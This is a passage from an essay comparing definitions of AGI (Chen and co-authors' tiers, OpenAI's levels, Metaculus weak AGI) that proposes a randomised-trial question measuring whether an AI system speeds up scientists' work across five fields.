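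A model can evidently have some of the abilities of full AGI before it has all those of minimal AGI. However, parts of Todd's list quickly became outdated. He noted that the best models couldn't beat children at Pokémon, but GPT-6 Astra finished Portal in September. Legg could also reply that a proof isn't a new scientific theory and that full AGI requires much more than mathematics.

### The claim that AGI is already here

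In early 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all at the University of California San Diego, argued in Nature that current language models already are AGI. They judge a machine as we judge other people, by what it can do. They think it would be unfair to require a model to know everything or excel at every task, since people count as intelligent without doing either. They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, pointing out that Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

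They use three tiers of evidence instead of a single test, as Johnson describes in the university's account of the argument. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and the ability to hold an adequate conversation. The middle tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They argue that the best models meet the first two tiers, and that the third, which few people reach, is a standard for superhuman intelligence.

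Very few people make a revolutionary discovery. Most scientists do research that doesn't revolutionise anything, and the tiers have no obvious place for that work. A competent microbiologist spends years choosing experiments, noticing when one has gone wrong and deciding what to try next. Solving PhD-level problems is only part of this, as the gap between language models' exam scores and their results on research projects shows.

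Alfredo Vannacci (2026) makes a different objection in *AI and the human mind*. He argues that Chen and his co-authors are wrong to treat people and models as two black boxes and compare their outputs. We don't fully understand how the human mind produces its behaviour, and our idea of intelligence comes from people in the first place. But engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so we don't need to attribute intelligence to them. To establish AGI, he would want behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

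A computer's behaviour always follows from its program and inputs, so it's hard to see how any machine could meet this condition, even one that cured cancer. The explanation is also less complete than Vannacci suggests. Knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't explain why it produced a correct proof and not a plausible wrong one, and Bergen says that researchers don't understand why the systems succeeded. If neuroscientists explained the brain completely, we wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent. Vannacci's argument, like Searle's about the Chinese room, is mainly about what lies behind a performance, and scientists can find a model useful without settling that.

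*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the Nature article moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same. The difference matters because AGI has become a technical term with several stricter meanings. Someone can accept that a model has general intelligence and still deny that it matches skilled people at most cognitive work.

Todd rejected similar claims about GPT-5.3 and Claude Code for roughly this reason. He thinks skilled people are the right comparison, since employers don't hire at random. He also worries that calling existing models AGI makes real AGI sound less important. People who conclude that AGI has arrived and changed little may be unprepared for a system that can replace most workers. This concern is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it isn't evidence about what the models can do.

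### One model, eight verdicts

GPT-6 Astra's rating varies greatly between these schemes. Nobody has published official ratings for most of them, so the ratings in the table are judgements based on the available evidence. The table also includes weak AGI for comparison.

| Scheme | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and co-authors' tiers | AGI | Older models had already met the first two tiers |
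| OpenAI's research goals | Intern, but not researcher | OpenAI's own measurements of its agents |
| OpenAI's five levels | Level 3, and level 4 in mathematics | Whether success in one field is enough |
| Levels of AGI | On the border of Emerging and Competent AGI | How many long tasks count |
| Minimal AGI | Close, but probably not there | Learning from experience, and some everyday tasks |
| Weak AGI (Metaculus) | Not officially | Nobody has shown it passing all four tests |
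| A Definition of AGI | Not AGI, with a score of at least about 60 | Memory, vision and speed |
| General AI (Metaculus) | No | The two-hour conversation and the robot |

The Levels of AGI verdict is among the most debatable. GPT-6 Astra does better than people with PhDs on questions in their own subjects, which suggests a level well above Competent for short tasks with clear answers. But when Epoch AI tried a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch's own work, the model didn't meet the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A rater who included many week-long projects among the tasks would probably say Emerging, while one who used mostly exam questions would say Competent or higher.

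GPT-6 Astra's score of 60 is a cautious estimate. GPT-5 lost three points on induction and adaptation. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3, whose games have unstated rules, suggests that it would gain those points. It would then score at least 60 if it is no worse than GPT-5 at anything else. It is probably better at vision and several other abilities, but without long-term memory it can't score above 90.

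Whether GPT-6 Astra has such a memory depends on what the scorer allows. An agent can save notes in a file and read them the next day. If that counts, the model could earn some of the missing ten points, but if it has to learn without such aids, it may earn none. The same kind of choice about what to allow made a large difference to its score on ARC-AGI-3.

Forecasts of "AGI" can therefore differ by years even when the forecasters agree about the technology. Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, while the median Metaculus forecasts are 2027 for weak AGI and 2030 for general AI. Someone could accept all three forecasts and also agree with Chen and his co-authors that AGI has already arrived, without contradiction.

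## What should "weak AGI" require if it is to say something about science?

To be informative to scientists, a definition of "weak AGI" should require that one system measurably help working researchers in several unrelated fields. No existing scheme requires this. Some people would rather keep a fixed list of public tests, some want a broad profile of abilities, and some would drop the label.

### A fixed list of public tests

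A list of tests like Metaculus' is clear and easy to use. Anyone with access to a model can run a set of language puzzles in an afternoon, and people who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree on the score. If the list never changes, forecasts from 2020 can be compared with those from 2026. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and a fixed list is easier to assess than any alternative.

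But developers can train for a public list. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57% of the time. Wrong options are largely arbitrary, so a student who had never seen the exam would be very unlikely to guess them that often.

Keeping benchmark questions secret wouldn't solve this, because developers can still train on similar ones. A participant in the online discussion *Moving Goalposts* adds that benchmarks and training both need verifiable results, so more tests of the same kind won't close the gap between benchmarks and real work.

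The four Metaculus tests are adequate for settling bets, apart from the awkward limit on SAT exams. A defender of the list could accept the earlier points and still reply that a definition needs to do nothing more. But a chemist couldn't tell from the results whether to change how she works.

### A broad profile of abilities

People are the clearest example of general intelligence, so a definition of AGI that most people would fail is probably bad. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* makes this argument and proposes its own stages. A weak AGI would reason as well as a person but might lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to learn on the job. A strong AGI could do everything the average person can do on a computer. The author worries that if the first milestone requires genius, the public will get no warning until very late.

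One reader objected that everything interesting humanity does involves things most people can't do. The objection is reasonable for science, because a system could match the average adult on every ability in a profile and still not help a chemist design a synthesis.

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that people have general intelligence. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but computers play far better, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, because a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

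Scientists don't need to settle that dispute, but it reveals a weakness of human profiles. They leave out things people can't do, such as scoring 18,000 papers on superconductivity for the explanations they support. A laboratory might value a system that can do this more than another assistant with ordinary abilities.

Developers can also train for a profile of abilities if it has a single pass mark. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) suggests testing whether abilities persist when evaluators change the conditions at random. They might impose a delay, take away a tool or start a new session with an empty context. A model that remembers instructions only because the whole conversation is still in its input would fail in the new session. The results would be useful to anyone planning a long project, although they wouldn't show how much time the model would save.

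### Should people give up the label?

In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could mistake the explosion and the bomb affected the world at once. They expect that AGI will have no clear threshold and that people will take decades to reorganise their work around it.

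They also argue that every way of defining AGI fails. A definition based on economic impact describes the world as much as the machine, and nobody can apply it until the impact has happened. Definitions based on humanlike understanding are hard to apply because it is difficult to observe what goes on inside a model. Those based on behaviour usually turn into benchmarks, which developers can beat without making anything useful. So if a company announced AGI tomorrow, businesses and governments would have no reason to do anything differently.

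Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, are more concerned about how the term "AGI" affects research. People who use it seem to agree on a goal when they don't. Calling a tool "general" lets its makers postpone deciding what it is for, which the paper calls "generality debt". Companies can also claim that a system will replace experts in a field without asking any of them. The paper recommends pursuing many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

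Microsoft and OpenAI had to deal with the vagueness of "AGI" in a contract. OpenAI's board originally had the right to declare AGI and end Microsoft's access to its technology. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an expert panel would have to verify any such claim, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. But natlikethat reports in *Why there is no AGI* that they removed the clause in April 2026 and used a fixed date in 2032 instead, which doesn't require anyone to decide whether AGI has been achieved.

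Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the term "AGI" attracts too much hype for careful definitions to help, though they admit they can't rule out that a better definition would. They also think people like the term because it promises a single goal for the whole field.

These are strong arguments against relying on the term, but not against asking a precise question with the term in its title. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* recommends asking when particular capabilities will arrive, and a question about when AI will be able to help scientists would do that. Since forecasters are unlikely to stop using the term, it might as well refer to something scientists care about.

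### AlphaFold and the new graduate student

Most scientists want to know about measured usefulness, but usefulness alone can't define general intelligence, since AlphaFold is useful without being general. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that can fold both proteins and laundry to be worse at proteins than a specialist.

A new graduate student has the opposite profile. Suppose that in her first two months in a neuroscience laboratory, she takes up five hours of her supervisor's time each week and saves him two, so he would get more done without her. A year later, she takes up two hours and saves him 15. She had general intelligence all along, but a trial in her first month would have found negative uplift.

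She started with the ability to learn, and Goldfeder and colleagues would measure AI systems by how fast they acquire new skills. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) gives a laboratory example of why this matters. Dwarkesh Patel had dinner with a biologist who had to tell whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a system to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and nobody will build a new training programme for every small task. A person can learn such a task from a few comments.

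A test of usefulness should therefore use tasks from scientists' own projects, which depend on this kind of local knowledge, and allow some time for learning.

Requiring help in several fields rules out AlphaFold, but not every simple tool. In 1998, a search engine would have saved time for chemists, economists and historians, but only by helping them find things. Also requiring help with analysis, writing and planning would rule out search engines.

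This requirement is demanding in one respect, because no single person could speed up the work of mathematicians, chemists and ecologists. Passing would be strong evidence of broad ability, but failing would be only weak evidence against it, since a system that failed might still be as general as a person.

### Price, access and habit

The same model can be useful in one laboratory and useless in another. A model that saves a biologist four hours on an analysis is well worth $20 but probably not $2,000. Safeguards may block a virologist's questions but not a geologist's. Someone who has never used an agent may spend the first afternoon installing it.

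Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that it's a "category error" to test in a laboratory whether AI outperforms people at their jobs. They point out that an AI system can't do a medical researcher's job unless people let it run experiments on patients, and that people shouldn't allow this however capable the system is.

This is a good objection to asking whether a system can replace a scientist, but it is less of a problem for measuring uplift, where the scientist keeps her job and follows the usual rules. A drug's effect also depends on the dose and on whether patients take it, and doctors still test drugs by fixing the dose and running a trial. Researchers could likewise fix the price of a model, give everyone access and let them practise first.

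Such a trial would also help explain why adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly blame the time people need to change products, training and rules. Patel argued in December 2025 that this explanation was an excuse for missing capabilities, since companies quickly find work for skilled immigrants and would find it even faster for an AI system with the same skills. If scientists with free access and some practice still gained little, that would support Patel. A large gain from a system that few scientists elsewhere were using would support Narayanan and Kapoor.

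### What a usefulness test has to settle in advance

Seven choices could change the verdict on the same system, so the question has to settle them before anyone sees a result.

| Choice | What can go wrong if the question leaves it open |
|---|---|
| Comparison group | A developer compares its users with people who chose not to use AI |
| Quality, judged blind | Scientists finish sooner because they do worse work, or judges favour the method they like |
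| Checking cost | The clock stops when the model answers, before the scientist has read the answer |
| Number of fields | A large gain in computer science hides the lack of one in biology |
| Human help allowed | The developer's engineers sit beside the scientists and fix problems |
| Cost limit | The system saves a day's work by using a month's salary in computing |
| Who decides | The company that wants the label also awards it |

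### A draft question

The following question is an illustration, and its numbers are choices that other people could reasonably make differently.

*Will a weakly general AI system help scientists in several fields by the end of 2029?* The answer is yes if a randomised trial reports by 31 December 2029 and meets all these conditions:

1. Every participant uses the same version of one AI system, which any scientist could buy when the trial began. Participants have at least 20 hours of practice with it beforehand.
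2. The trial includes at least 200 published scientists, with 40 each from mathematics, economics, neuroscience, chemistry and ecology.
3. The organisers pick five tasks from each scientist's existing work plan, for a total of 1,000. Each should take between four and 40 hours. Reading, analysis, writing and planning each make up a quarter of the tasks in every field.
4. Within each field, a lottery assigns half of the tasks to the system. For the other half, scientists may use their normal software, including specialised tools like AlphaFold, but no language model. If they abandon more than 5% of the tasks, the trial doesn't count.
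5. The organisers count all the time anyone spends on a task, including instructing the system, checking its work and getting help from other people. They add any time lost to errors that come to light within six months.
6. Two specialists score each result from 0 to 10 without knowing how the scientist produced it. In every field that counts towards a yes, the average score with the system is at most half a point lower than without it.
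7. The system costs an average of no more than $100 per task at public prices.
8. The system reduces the average time by at least 25% in four of the five fields and in three of the four kinds of work.
9. Three scientists with no financial ties to an AI developer decide by majority vote, using published data. The organisers name them before the trial begins.

If no suitable trial reports in time, the question is void. It shouldn't resolve as no, because a missing test isn't a missing ability.

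With 200 tasks in each field, a measured saving of 25% would have a confidence interval from about 10% to 37%, if tasks vary in length as much as in the earlier example of a ten-hour task. That's imprecise for one field, but requiring a 25% saving in at least four fields makes a lucky pass unlikely. A system that really saved 15% everywhere would have about a 9% chance of reaching 25% in any one field, and almost no chance of doing so in four. One that saved 35% everywhere would meet that requirement about 97% of the time. One that saved exactly 25% everywhere would meet it less than one time in five, so the rule is more likely to fail a borderline system than to pass it.

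### Running the question against an imagined trial

Suppose a trial reports these average times per task. To keep the example simple, tasks done without the system cause no later losses.

| Field | Without the system | With it, at completion | With it, after six months | Final saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 10 hours | 5.5 hours | 6.2 hours | 38% |
| Neuroscience | 10 hours | 6.0 hours | 6.9 hours | 31% |
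| Chemistry | 10 hours | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 26% |
| Ecology | 10 hours | 7.2 hours | 8.3 hours | 17% |
| Mathematics | 10 hours | 8.6 hours | 8.7 hours | 13% |

The blind scores are about the same with and without the system in every field, and the average cost is $60. The system saves 30% of the time spent on reading, 35% on analysis, 28% on writing and 7% on planning, which meets the condition on kinds of work. But the time saved reaches 25% in only three fields, so the system does not qualify as weak AGI.

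The trial could easily have produced a false positive. At completion the system had saved 28% in ecology, enough for ecology to count as its fourth field. Over the next six months, ecologists found errors that added an average of 1.1 hours of work per task. Perhaps the system had merged two species with similar names, and nobody noticed until a second dataset arrived. The blind judges saw only a tidy analysis. The condition on later errors prevents this mistake but requires a six-month wait. An average across fields would also have hidden the problem, because the final savings average exactly 25%.

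The answer could wrongly be no if scientists held back the tasks on which AI helps most, as the developers in METR's study did. Suppose 80 of every 100 chemistry tasks take nine hours by hand and eight with the system, and the other 20 take 14 hours by hand and five with it. The system then cuts the average from 10 hours to 7.4, or by 26%. If the chemists kept the 20 tedious tasks out of the trial, the measured saving would be only 11%. If the ecologists had found no late errors, that difference in chemistry would have decided the overall result. The organisers prevent this by picking tasks from existing work plans, and the limit on abandoned tasks stops people from dropping the tedious ones later.

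The wording can't remove every problem. Participants know when they have the system, and may work harder with it because they want it to succeed. Some errors take years to surface. The trial also uses about 8,750 hours of scientists' time, which at an assumed $100 an hour costs $875,000 before paying the judges. A fixed list of tests costs almost nothing by comparison, which is the best reason to keep one as well.

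### When is a new threshold a moved goalpost?

Anyone who proposes a harder question just as models come close to meeting the old one will be accused of moving the goalposts. According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever machines meet the existing definition. People saw chess as a sign of thinking, but much less so after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

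Patel thinks some shifting of the definition of AGI is justified. If he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that his old definition had been too narrow. People often can't tell what is missing until they see something better. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares this to computer animation. Its author used to admire an animated character's hair, then laugh at it a year later after seeing hair that moved properly.

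That is true, but it could excuse any revision. If a machine's success is enough to show that a test was too easy, no machine can ever qualify. A revision is a correction when separate evidence shows that the test didn't measure what people wanted it to. There was plenty of such evidence with Deep Blue, which could do nothing except play chess. Suppose a system passed the draft question and a critic then demanded seven fields. The demand would be an evasion unless the critic could name something that success in five fields had failed to predict.

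It also helps to say in advance what would change your mind. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, gave managing a profitable vending machine as an example of a useful task that Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't do. This is easy to check, and if a later model succeeds, she can't fairly dismiss the task as irrelevant. By contrast, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* listed several tasks that models failed and said that later success on them would not change its conclusion.

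That position is defensible because developers could fix the specific failures after reading about them. But the author then needs another test, such as new tasks of the same kind, kept secret until the models attempt them. Without one, no success by the models could overturn the conclusion drawn from their failures.

ARC Prize's stated method is to keep making benchmarks that are easy for people and hard for AI until the gap between the two disappears (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Because the organisers announced this rule beforehand, they aren't evading a result when they release new puzzles. But a determined designer might always find another odd puzzle that people solve and models don't, long after the difference has stopped mattering to anyone's work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also suspect that each new version becomes another score for companies to chase.

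People can also make the criteria for AGI easier to meet, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare some near-future system AGI. The same standard applies to those companies. Dropping Metaculus' limit on SAT exams in the training data would be a correction, because the limit doesn't test whether a model can do mathematics, but dropping the Atari game because a favoured model keeps failing it would be an evasion.

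*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that someone always chooses how strict a definition is, and that this choice affects the verdict. The 25% and the number of fields in the draft question are both such choices. People who revise a threshold should therefore publish their reasons and keep the old question open under its old wording. If a model passes the four tests from 2020, it has reached weak AGI as Metaculus defined it, and the forecasters who predicted the date deserve their points. The draft question needs its own name, such as "weak AGI for science", so that nobody can use it to take those points away.
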